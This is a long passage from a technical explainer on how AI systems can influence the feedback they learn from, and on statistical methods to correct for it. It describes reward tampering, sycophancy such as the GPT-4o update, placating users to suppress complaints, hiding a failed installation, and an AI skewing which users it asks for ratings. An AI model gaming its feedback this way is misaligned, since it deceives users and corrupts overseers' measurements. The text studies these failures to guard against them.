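Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a message in an envelope. If the agent is told to pursue whatever message will be there in an hour, it can write its own. It can't choose its goal this way if it is told to pursue the message that was there an hour ago. The same is true if it is told to pursue the message that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on, because writing a message now reveals nothing about what that message would have been.

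They tested this on a small grid. Money for the banker lay one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope for the doctor lay one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer determined the correct reward.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its reward by its own measure | Its true reward | Reward of counterfactual agent |
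|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks mother, then takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, equally likely | Asks father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its reward becomes the banker reward only when it hears the answer. In the second, it also knows the answer but avoids hearing it. Until it hears the answer, its reward is an even mix of the banker and doctor rewards, so the money counts for 5. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and earns nothing useful when the mother would have disagreed.

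The counterfactual agent scores better partly because of how the experiment defines success. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have counted as correct. The method fixes the target preference in advance, but the developer still has to choose it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process will almost certainly be riggable if it lets people change the target while the agent is running, so developers would have to decide a great deal beforehand.

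### Comparison with ignorability

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss missing data, so the comparison here extends their definitions. Ignorability concerns whether modelling how the feedback came to be recorded would change a developer's conclusion, while the other two properties concern whether the AI's choices can change that conclusion.

The properties all hold when a Bayesian learner has a correct model of truthful answers about a fixed preference, and the AI chooses questions using only the shared record. The developer can then ignore how the AI chose its questions. The learner's average posterior equals its prior whatever the AI asks, and only the person's preference determines which reward is right.

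They also fail together in the earlier example of a chatbot that privately knows which of three values a user cares about most but never asks about the developer's working guess. Naive updating always gives that guess a probability of 1/2. If the chatbot ignored what it knew and tossed a coin to choose between the other two questions, naive updating would give the guess a probability of 1/2 two-thirds of the time and zero otherwise, which averages 1/3. Using its private knowledge raises the expected probability from 1/3 to 1/2, so the process is riggable.

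A process can be uninfluenceable and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a developer trains a new AI only on an archive of ratings that users chose to leave on old replies, and dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating. The new AI cannot change the approval rate in the archive, but that rate is lower than it would be if every user had left a rating.

The child's question shows the reverse. In all three versions, given what the learner already knows, the choice of parent doesn't depend on the unasked parent's answer. That answer is therefore missing at random (MAR), and the child could use the data to estimate what each parent would say. The problem is that whichever answer the child hears is treated as the definition of the right career. The target is not fixed, and checking for MAR and distinctness would not reveal this.

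| Example | Can the developer ignore the feedback process? | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen from the shared record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteered ratings of old replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parents with independent answers | Yes, to estimate their answers | Yes | No |
| Parents certain to disagree | Yes, to estimate their answers | No | No |
| Questions chosen with private knowledge | No | No | No |

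Even ignorable data can lead to a riggable process if the developer summarises them badly. In the earlier MAR example, an AI rewarded for its raw average rating could raise that average by asking mostly coding users for ratings, since they were more often satisfied. Weighting the ratings by task type would remove this incentive.

### Two ways to remove the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a program that rewards rocks. The user will correct the program if the agent visits them. The agent can also change the settings itself, and a standard agent does so to earn reward for both rocks and diamonds.

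In direct learning, the agent pursues the user's intended reward, which it never observes, and treats feedback only as evidence about that reward. Such an agent visits the user early to find out what they want. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative, if the feedback does not itself change the world, it reveals nothing about how the world works, and the reward does not depend on the feedback. The first assumption would fail if, for example, a company published its ratings and people used them to choose a chatbot.

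Direct learning also needs a likelihood, a rule giving the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible intended reward. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never sees the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule from data. Suppose half of users are satisfied and always click thumbs-up, while dissatisfied users do so 30 per cent of the time after a compliment and never without one. When a thumbs-up follows a compliment, a learner with the right likelihood puts the chance of satisfaction at 0.5 / 0.65 = 77 per cent. Its estimate averages 50 per cent with or without compliments, so the AI cannot raise the average by giving them, and they make the ratings less informative. If the designer didn't know that compliments had this effect, the learner would take every thumbs-up as proof of satisfaction. Compliments would then raise its average estimate to 65 per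 cent, making the process riggable again.

In the other approach, the counterfactual one, the agent pursues the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. For a chatbot, this policy might be to give plain replies without compliments. The designer does not need to write down a likelihood, but the agent has to learn how its behaviour affects the user's feedback, and those causes must work the same way under the safe policy as in reality. The first two assumptions of direct learning also apply to the reward function that the user updates, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on that function's own settings.

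Both kinds of agent may disregard a real correction. A direct learner will do so if its likelihood wrongly treats the correction as uninformative. A counterfactual learner may do so if the user would never have made the correction under the safe policy, perhaps because they noticed the problem only after seeing the AI's actual work. Both also have an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could extend to forcefully interrogating the user. They suggest designing the agent to ignore possible changes to the learning process when it plans, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process.

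Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, offer a less demanding method for one kind of influence. At each step, the AI takes one action but gets feedback on another, drawn independently from the same policy. For example, the AI might be able to press a button that adds 5 to any score. A person would give useful work a score of 1 and pressing the button a score of 0. In standard training, pressing the button earns 5 and work earns 1. In decoupled training, pressing the button raises the score of whichever action the person is judging, so on average work still scores 1 more than pressing the button.

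In simulations, agents trained this way did their task without tampering, while standard agents tampered. The guarantee assumes that the influence changes all scores by the same amount. Putting a user in a good mood might come close to this, but persuading them that flattery is helpful would raise the scores of flattering replies more than those of other replies.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after an update is that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the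 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update, which had added users' thumbs ratings to the training reward, passed review. Results on the company's standard tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on their judgement alone, and released it because of the positive signals from users.

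The user trial was a weak check on the new training signal, because OpenAI's trials also draw on thumbs ratings. If users click thumbs-up because the model agrees with them, agreement will raise both the reward in training and the score in the trial, and the two results will match because they share an error. The expert testers drew on different information, so their doubts were more informative than the small number of testers might suggest. The decision to release also favoured a model for its effect on user feedback, much as the replacement step did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although no one intended this.

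It is less clear how much of the sycophancy the thumbs data caused. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that the company already used thumbs data to shape its models. The weight OpenAI gave thumbs data may therefore have mattered more than whether it used them at all.

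Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, which could have isolated the signal's effect. They also don't show whether agreeable replies got high ratings because users liked them, because the replies changed users' judgement, or because dissatisfied users stopped leaving ratings. Shapira and colleagues describe the wider evidence that human feedback increases sycophancy as mostly observational. The GPT-4o case is consistent with human feedback having this effect, and it shows how a live trial can miss the problem. However, it gives no evidence that the model planned to influence its ratings, and it concerns only one update, so it doesn't show an error growing over several rounds of training.

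## Correcting for selection that is known or can be measured

A developer who knows how likely each judgement was to reach the training data can often correct for the selection by inverse propensity weighting, which divides each judgement by that probability. In the earlier MAR example, one in five coding users left a rating, but only one in twenty conversational users did, so each coding rating stands for five users and each conversational rating for twenty. The 80 thumbs up for code and the 15 for conversation then count as 80 × 5 + 15 × 20 = 700 satisfied users out of 1,000. This gives the correct figure of 70 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the raw ratings.

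### Why the weights work

Let Y_i be 1 if user i would give a thumbs-up and 0 if not. Let R_i be 1 if the rating is on record and 0 if not, and let π_i be its propensity. The weighted estimate of satisfaction among N users is

(1/N) × Σ R_i × Y_i / π_i

User i adds Y_i / π_i to the sum with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution is

π_i × (Y_i / π_i) + (1 − π_i) × 0 = Y_i

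On average, the estimate therefore equals the figure the developer would have got if every user had given a rating. The developer can use the same weights in training by dividing the penalty for each recorded comparison by its propensity. The sum of these weighted penalties then equals, on average, the total penalty for the full set of comparisons.

The derivation needs each user's true propensity, which may depend on the user's answer. In the MNAR example, 500 coding users left 20 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Satisfied users rated 5 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 20 per cent, so the correct weights give 20 / 0.05 = 400 satisfied users and 20 / 0.2 = 100 dissatisfied ones. A developer who knew only the overall rate of 8 per cent would estimate 250 of each. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019), a paper on recommender systems,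 warns that the weighted estimate becomes biased if the developer models the propensities wrongly.

*CausalRM*, a method from 2026, applies this kind of weighting to reward models. It uses the probability that a user gives feedback on a response, and also models errors in the feedback. Its reported gains include 49 per cent on WildGuardMix and 33 per cent on HarmBench, two safety tests. Weights that depend only on the response can correct for some responses attracting more feedback than others, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same response giving feedback at different rates.

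### Propensities near zero

Small propensities make the weights large and the estimate unstable. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations are about medicine, all 500 users are satisfied, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving a rating. The developer gets one medical rating on average, and it counts as 500 users. But there is a 37 per cent chance of getting none, so that the estimate includes no satisfied medical users, and an 18 per cent chance of getting two, which count as 1,000. Capping the weights at 50 would make the estimate steadier, but it would also reduce the average count of satisfied medical users from 500 to about 50.

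Weights can also correct for which outputs people judged. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, estimate how people would rate a new model's texts from their ratings of existing ones. Each rating gets the weight

P_new(text) / P_old(text)

which is the probability that the new model writes the text divided by the probability that the text came up in the original study. The method relies on studies that assign texts to readers at random. If readers choose for themselves, people who use hate speech are both more likely to read hateful texts and more likely to rate them highly.

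The method also requires overlap, meaning that any text the new model can write could also have come up in the study. Lin and colleagues expect this requirement to cause little trouble in practice, partly because developers often tune a model on similar texts first. Even with overlap, the weights can be extreme. If the new model is 10 per cent more likely to choose each word of a 100-word reply, the weight is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000.

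Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal assumptions include consistency, meaning that the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those responses. Another is unconfoundedness, meaning that no hidden factor affects both what someone judges and how they judge it. Overlap can also fail for combinations of features. Real users write their own prompts, so what they ask about may be closely tied to what they want. Suppose 95 in 100 medical questions come from people who want caution and 5 from people who want brevity. For both groups to count equally, each judgement from the smaller group has to count 19 times as much as one from the larger. If all 100 came from people who want caution, we couldn't learn how the others judge medical answers by reweighting the data.

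Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study this problem by varying the correlation between the type of prompt and the user's objective. They show that naive reward models can fail under this kind of confounding, and that models designed to account for the causal structure can be more robust. They also recommend that developers make targeted changes to how they collect data. In the medical example, a developer could ask people who want brevity to judge some medical answers.

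### Why one correct model out of two is enough

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a model m(x) that predicts each answer from recorded features x. It starts with the predictions for everyone, then uses the recorded answers to correct them:

(1/N) × Σ [ m(x_i) + R_i × (Y_i − m(x_i)) / π(x_i) ]

Take one type of task, and write p for its true propensity and μ for its true rate of satisfaction. If satisfied and dissatisfied users of that type are equally likely to leave a rating, the average error is

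(p / π − 1) × (μ − m)

This is a product, so it is zero if either the assumed propensity π or the prediction m is right.

Suppose the true satisfaction rate for coding is 80 per cent and the true propensity is 0.2.

| Prediction | Assumed propensity | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 0.25 (wrong) | 80% |
| 60% (wrong) | 0.25 (wrong) | 76% |
| 60% (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 140% |

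When the prediction and the assumed propensity are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply into a smaller error than that of the prediction alone. When the assumed propensity is far too low, the correction overshoots and makes the estimate less accurate than the prediction alone.

The two models may also fail together. In the MNAR example, a prediction fitted to the coding ratings would be 50 per cent, because half of them are positive, and the estimated propensity would be 8 per cent. The thumbs up and thumbs down would then cancel out in the correction, leaving the estimate at 50 per cent instead of 80. Neither model accounts for dissatisfied users rating more often, so having two gives no protection.

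Double robustness is most useful when the developer controls the selection. Lin and colleagues prove that their doubly robust version is unbiased if either the study's probabilities or the prediction model is correct. In a randomised study the developer knows the probabilities, and so can fit the prediction model to any data, even volunteered ratings that have selection problems. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model predicts badly, and its variance falls if the model predicts well.

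*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar guarantee for training on comparisons. Its method is consistent if either the model of people's preferences or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy describes how the responses were generated, so getting it right would not correct for unhappy users who never gave a judgement.

### Ranking models when earlier votes decide the next comparison

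Platforms that rank language models by human votes often use earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next. If the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ranking can then depend on which pairs came up most often, just as the apparent effect of length depended on which replies people compared.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use weights to remove this dependence. They aim for the Bradley-Terry scores that would fit best if every pair of models counted equally, and divide each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. Their guarantee requires that:

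- every pair always has at least some minimum chance of selection;
- the selection probabilities settle down over time;
- the choice of pair does not depend on the coming vote, given the prompt and the earlier data.

A platform that runs its own lottery can meet all of these conditions, but votes are scarce. In October 2026, given the statistical uncertainty, the true rank of the top model on one platform's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Sargent and colleagues therefore add an AI judge's predictions for prompts that no person has voted on, and use the human votes to correct the judge's bias, as in a doubly robust estimate.

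The test of the method used responses from ten models, with a reward model in place of voters and 10,000 votes per trial. Every sampling rule in the table below picked a pair at random one time in ten. The figures show how often 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models' scores, for the worst of the 45 pairs.

| Pairs the platform favours | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | AI judge alone | Both, unweighted | Both, weighted |
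|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top five models | 40% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Models with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 0% | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 0% | 17% | 88% |

Weighting made little difference under the 2024 rule because that rule chose pairs almost uniformly. Under the rule that favoured the top five models, each pair involving a weaker model came up about once in 450 votes, so its result counted about 40 times as much as a result from a pair within the top five. Adding the AI judge reduced the average squared error by 30 to 36 per cent compared with weighted votes alone.

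A good judge also lets the platform show people fewer of the expensive comparisons. In a separate simulation, this cut costs by 53 per cent when the judge knew the true preference probabilities, but by only 14 per cent with a mediocre judge and hardly at all with a useless one. Sargent and colleagues prove that the platform can't stop asking people altogether. If the chance of showing a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of how often one model beats the other can keep improving at the usual rate, where quadrupling the votes halves the error. This holds even with a fixed AI judge, because people's votes are partly unpredictable.

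### Asking a sample of silent users

Developers rarely know the propensities of volunteered ratings, but they can create known ones by asking some of the people who stayed silent. In the 10,000-conversation example, the placating model got 240 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, leaving 9,680 silent users. Suppose the developer picks 200 of them at random and asks whether they were satisfied, and 119 say yes. That is 59.5 per cent, so the overall estimate is

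(240 + 0.595 × 9,680) / 10,000 ≈ 60%

Only the silent group's share is uncertain. It makes up 96.8 per cent of the total, so the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × 0.968 × √(0.595 × 0.405 / 200) ≈ 6.6 percentage points

and the interval runs from about 53 to 67 per cent. It excludes the 75 per cent approval in the raw ratings. If the developer had also surveyed 200 silent users of the old model, the estimated difference between the models would have a margin of about 9 points, small enough to rule out the apparent rise of 32.

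This is another use of inverse propensity weighting. Each surveyed user had a 200 in 9,680 chance of selection and so counts as 48.4 users. The developer does not need to know why the others stayed silent or how strongly their silence depended on satisfaction.

The calculation assumes that all 200 people answer. If 40 do not, their missing answers could move the estimate by up to 19 points, which is more than the full width of the interval. Offering payment, sending reminders or keeping the question short may help, since a smaller sample with nearly complete answers can be more useful than a large one with many gaps.

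It also assumes that the AI has not influenced the answers. An apology that stops someone from clicking thumbs-down may also lead them to say in the survey that they were satisfied. The survey would then overestimate the number of satisfied users, even if everyone responded.

A prediction model can make the survey more precise. The developer predicts satisfaction for every silent user, then uses the 200 answers to estimate and remove the predictions' average error. If the predictions explain 36 per cent of the variation in the answers, the margin of error falls by a fifth, from 6.6 points to 5.3. Without a model, the developer would need to survey about 312 people to get the same margin.

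### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

The same approach works when an AI judge has labelled every comparison and people have labelled a few. Suppose the judge picks the longer reply 70 per cent of the time overall. On a random sample with both kinds of label, the judge picks the longer reply 72 per cent of the time and people pick it 58 per cent of the time. Subtracting this 14-point difference from the judge's overall 70 per cent gives an estimate that people would pick the longer reply 56 per cent of the time overall.

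Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this subtraction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Their version, DDPO, uses the loss

loss on AI labels − (loss on AI labels − loss on human labels)

where the part in brackets comes only from comparisons with both kinds of label. If those comparisons contain a different mix of responses from the rest, the method weights them to match. In their theory, the number of human labels needed for a given error from the correction is roughly proportional to how often the judge disagrees with people.

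In most of the experiments, they started with data sets that had trusted labels and flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the true labels for a random 20 per cent of comparisons. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and with DPO on all the true labels. In another experiment, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied the labels treated as human. The figures below are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference replies for the other tasks.

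| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72% | 79% | 84% |

In dialogue, DDPO closed about 92 per cent of the gap between mixed and true labels with random flips, but only 60 per cent with the weak AI judge. The result with the judge is probably the better guide to practice, because a real judge may consistently prefer long answers or ones that resemble its own, whereas random flips weaken every preference without favouring any kind of reply.

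Xia and colleagues also propose DIPO, which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model and is doubly robust. It has stronger theoretical guarantees, but its results were more modest. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66 to 72 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for training on true labels and 73 per cent for an existing method that did not correct for bias.

These methods depend on how the developer chooses the comparisons that people label. If people label a random 20 per cent, the developer can use those labels to estimate the judge's error on the rest. If people labelled only the comparisons that users had complained about, the correction would apply the judge's error on those comparisons to all the others, unless the developer knew the selection probabilities and weighted the labels to account for them.

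### Recovering missing rewards from other variables

Sometimes nobody can go back and ask for the missing rewards, and the chance that a reward is missing depends on the reward itself. Two recent papers study this problem in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Both use a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that is related to the reward but, among cases with the same reward, is unrelated to whether the reward is missing.

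Suppose a developer tests every program that a chatbot writes, and the programs pass in 500 conversations and fail in 500. Satisfied users leave a rating with probability *a*, and dissatisfied users with probability *b*. The developer does not know *a* or *b* but assumes that neither depends on the test result.

| Test result | Conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 500 | 18 | 5 |
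| Failed | 500 | 8 | 30 |

The weighted ratings in each row have to add up to the number of conversations:

18/a + 5/b = 500 and 8/a + 30/b = 500

The only solution is a = 0.04 and b = 0.1. The 26 thumbs up therefore stand for 650 satisfied users, or 65 per cent, although only 43 per cent of the ratings were positive. Without the test results, the developer would have only one equation for the two unknowns.

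The answer depends on the assumption about a and b. Suppose the chatbot starts apologising whenever a program fails, which halves the complaints in that group from 30 to 15 without satisfying anyone. The same calculation then gives a satisfaction rate of 57 per cent. The tests are no longer a valid shadow variable, because the test result now affects whether dissatisfied users respond.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, apply this idea to sequences of decisions that can end early, such as a course of treatment. They prove that analyzing only the recorded steps is consistent under MAR but can be biased under MNAR. To correct the bias, they estimate the chance of dropping out using a shadow variable, then use that estimate to weight the recorded steps.

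In simulations with 1,000 sequences and MNAR dropout, the weights cut the average error from −0.61 to −0.02. The share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the true value rose from 82 to 94 per cent. Wang and colleagues also took 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis and deleted the later part of some according to a known MNAR rule. The estimated value of doctors' usual decisions was 1.08 from the complete records, 0.50 from the incomplete ones without weighting and 0.99 with it. On the original records, where the true reason for dropout is unknown, weighting changed the estimates by much less than their standard errors.

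Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use what happens next as the shadow variable, so that the analyst does not have to find a separate one. Their method learns a bridge function b, which turns the next state into a stand-in for the reward:

average of b(next state), given the reward and the current situation = the reward

Suppose 70 per cent of satisfied users and 20 per cent of dissatisfied users return within a week. Counting a return as 1.6 and a failure to return as −0.4 gives

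- for satisfied users, 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1;
- for dissatisfied users, 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

The developer can work out these two values from users who left ratings and apply them to those who did not. If half the silent users return, the average value among them is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so 60 per cent of them were satisfied. The developer does not need to estimate how likely anyone was to leave a rating.

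The next state has to carry enough information about the reward. To recover a five-star rating, for example, it needs at least five distinguishable values whose probabilities change with the rating in sufficiently different ways. If the next state depends only weakly on the reward, small errors also have a large effect on the estimate. In the example of returning users, an error of one percentage point in the return rate changes estimated satisfaction by two percentage points. If satisfied users returned 50 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 45 per cent, the same error would change it by 20 percentage points.

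Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on 13,943 records of patients with sepsis, in which they hid some of the rewards. At every level of missing data they tried, from about 20 to 80 per cent, it had lower error than the other methods, including an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' weighting approach.

Both papers tested their methods on medical decisions, and chatbot ratings may not meet their assumptions. Wei and colleagues assume that whether a reward is recorded is unrelated to what happens next, given the reward and the current situation. A chatbot that placates users could easily violate this assumption. If it soothes some dissatisfied users, they may be less likely to complain and more likely to come back, and the bridge function would then overestimate how many silent users are satisfied. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors of this kind could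 bias their estimates.

### Altered answers and hidden evidence

All of these weighting methods rely on the recorded answer being the one the developer wants. They can correct for whom the system asked and who replied, but they multiply any error in the replies. Suppose an AI hides a failed installation from a user who had a one in ten chance of entering the data, and the user approves. Weighting then counts that mistaken approval ten times. A follow-up survey can collect the same mistaken answers if the people it reaches still don't know about the failure. The developer has to show them the missing evidence or change the conditions under which they answer.

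The AI may also supply the propensities. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 600 of them satisfied, and everyone it asks for a rating gives one. It asks 90 per cent of the satisfied users and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones, and receives 540 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. It logs a propensity of 0.58 for every user. This matches the overall rate at which it asked, so a simple check would find nothing wrong, but the weighted estimate of satisfaction is 93 per cent instead of the true 60 per cent.

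This can happen without the AI lying. The AI may be unable to describe accurately why it asks one user and not another, or the developer may have estimated the 0.58 from the AI's past behaviour. In both cases, the number leaves out the part of the feedback process that depends on satisfaction.

A developer can avoid this problem by having separate software draw the sample, using random numbers that the AI cannot see or change. The draw is safer after the conversation ends, because an AI that knew in advance which users would be surveyed could take more care with them than with everyone else. If it did, the corrected estimate would be wrong even if the propensities were known exactly.

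## Sensitivity analysis: how much hidden influence would overturn a conclusion

Sensitivity analysis calculates how much influence on feedback it would take to overturn a conclusion. It doesn't detect whether that influence occurred, so people have to judge whether that much is plausible. In the 10,000-conversation example, the placating model got 240 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, an approval rate of 75 per cent, while the old model got 240 up and 320 down, or 43 per cent. Actual satisfaction was 60 per cent under both. Suppose the developer has only the ratings and can't survey the users who didn't leave one.

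### Worst-case bounds

The satisfaction rate among the new model's 10,000 users could be anywhere from 240 / 10,000 = 2.4 per cent, if all 9,680 silent users were dissatisfied, to 9,920 / 10,000 = 99.2 per cent, if all of them were satisfied. Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They hold whatever people's reasons for staying silent, as long as the recorded ratings are right. The gap between them equals the share of users who didn't respond, so a million conversations with the same response rate would still leave it at 96.8 points.

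Bounds this wide rarely show which of two models is better. The old model's bounds are 2.4 and 96.8 per cent, so the new model could be anywhere from 94.4 percentage points worse to 96.8 points better. The bounds would prove the new model better only if its thumbs up per conversation and the old model's thumbs down per conversation added up to more than 100 per cent. Here they add up to 5.6 per cent. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, likewise consider Manski's bounds too conservative to show whether one action is better than another.

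The bounds are more informative when less data is missing. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, lost 28 per cent of the responses in parts of one experiment to technical failures. In the remaining responses, one failure rate fell by an average of 72.9 per cent between two conditions. Counting every missing response as incorrect reduced the fall to 55.5 per cent, and allowing missing responses to differ moderately from recorded ones gave bounds of 12.3 to 77.8 per cent. The failure rate still fell under these assumptions, but the size of the fall became very uncertain. Inverse propensity weighting also gave 72.9 per cent, which is little reassurance if the responses were missing not at random (MNAR).

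### Limits on the response ratio

A developer may not know the response ratio but still be confident that it isn't 40. Rearranging the earlier formula that links approval to satisfaction gives the true odds of satisfaction:

true odds = observed odds × response ratio

The new model's observed odds are 240 / 80 = 3. If its response ratio is between 1/2 and 2, the true odds are between 1.5 and 6, and satisfaction is between 60 and 86 per cent. The true figure of 60 per cent is the lower end of that range because this model's ratio is exactly 1/2.

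| The ratio may differ from 1 by a factor of | New model's satisfaction | Old model's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 75% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 67–82% | 33–53% |
| 2 | 60–86% | 27–60% |
| 3 | 50–90% | 20–69% |
| 5 | 38–94% | 13–79% |

The limit at which a conclusion fails is its tipping point. For the claim that most users of the new model are satisfied, the tipping point is 3, because the true odds of satisfaction would be only 1 if dissatisfied users responded a third as often as satisfied ones. With only 320 ratings, a 95 per cent interval for the observed odds runs from about 2.3 to 3.9, so a cautious developer would lower the tipping point to 2.3 to allow for sampling error.

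Manski bounds are the extreme case of the same calculation. Satisfaction can be as low as 2.4 per cent only if every satisfied user leaves a rating and just 1 in 122 dissatisfied users does. It can be as high as 99.2 per cent only if every dissatisfied user leaves a rating and just 1 in about 41 satisfied users does.

The comparison between the models has a lower tipping point. The new model's observed odds are four times the old model's, so the apparent gain disappears if the new model's response ratio is a quarter of the old one's. If each ratio can differ from 1 by up to a factor of 2, the old model's could be 2 and the new model's 1/2, which would give both models true odds of 1.5. As in the earlier comparison of two chatbot versions, the result depends on the change in the ratio, not its level.

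Most product decisions depend on much smaller gains than 32 points. Suppose a new version raises approval from 75 to 76 per cent. The odds rise from 3 to 3.17, so a fall of about 5 per cent in the response ratio would explain the whole gain. Dissatisfied users would only need to leave ratings 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 8, and a larger sample would not correct for this.

A related check asks how many recorded judgements someone would have to remove to change a result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) applied it to rankings of language models. Removing 2 well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, while MT-bench, a smaller test, required removing 92 out of 3,355. These are worst-case removals, and random losses of the same size would hardly ever change the top model, but when an AI affects who responds, the missing votes aren't random either.

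### Other ways to state the limit

Rubin's derivation describes people's answers first and then the chance of recording each answer. A pattern-mixture model goes the other way. It describes the answers of people who responded, then states how the silent ones differ. The difference, δ (delta), is often a shift in log-odds:

log-odds of satisfaction among silent users = log-odds among respondents + δ

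If δ = 0, silent users of the new model are 75 per cent satisfied, like the respondents. If δ = −ln 2, their odds of being satisfied fall from 3 to 1.5, so 60 per cent are satisfied, and overall satisfaction is 0.032 × 75 + 0.968 × 60 = 60.5 per cent. The developer tries larger shifts and finds that overall satisfaction falls below 50 per cent when satisfaction among silent users drops below 49.2 per cent, at a δ of about −1.13.

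Some people will find δ easier to judge than a response ratio, since it concerns how silent users feel and not how often they click. The two are closely related. If a is the rate at which satisfied users leave ratings and b the rate at which dissatisfied users do, then

e^δ = (b / (1 − b)) / (a / (1 − a))

When few people respond, this is almost the response ratio. It is also in the same units as the output of a reward model that predicts the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The placating style scored ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the old one, and a δ 1.4 lower for placating replies than for old ones would almost exactly cancel that difference.

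Rosenbaum bounds come from observational studies of medical and social programmes. They compare any two people, i and j, who look the same in the records, and limit how much their odds of treatment can differ:

1/Γ ≤ [π_i / (1 − π_i)] / [π_j / (1 − π_j)] ≤ Γ

For feedback, π can be the chance that a user leaves a rating, or the chance that the AI treats the user in a particular way. Suppose a chatbot apologises to some users and not to others, and a developer pairs users with similar tasks, one who got an apology and one who did not. In 100 pairs, exactly one of the two users was satisfied, and in 65 of these it was the one who got the apology. If apologies had no effect and the chatbot chose at random, 65 or more such pairs would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time. But the chatbot may have apologised mainly to users who already seemed easy to please. With a limit of Γ, the chance that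 the satisfied user is the one who got the apology could be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), even if apologies do nothing. At Γ = 1.3 that chance is 57 per cent, and 65 or more such pairs would occur about one time in twenty. A fairly weak hidden bias in which users got apologies could therefore account for the finding.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares a person's true propensity π with the propensity p that the developer estimates from recorded features:

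1/Λ ≤ [π / (1 − π)] / [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Λ

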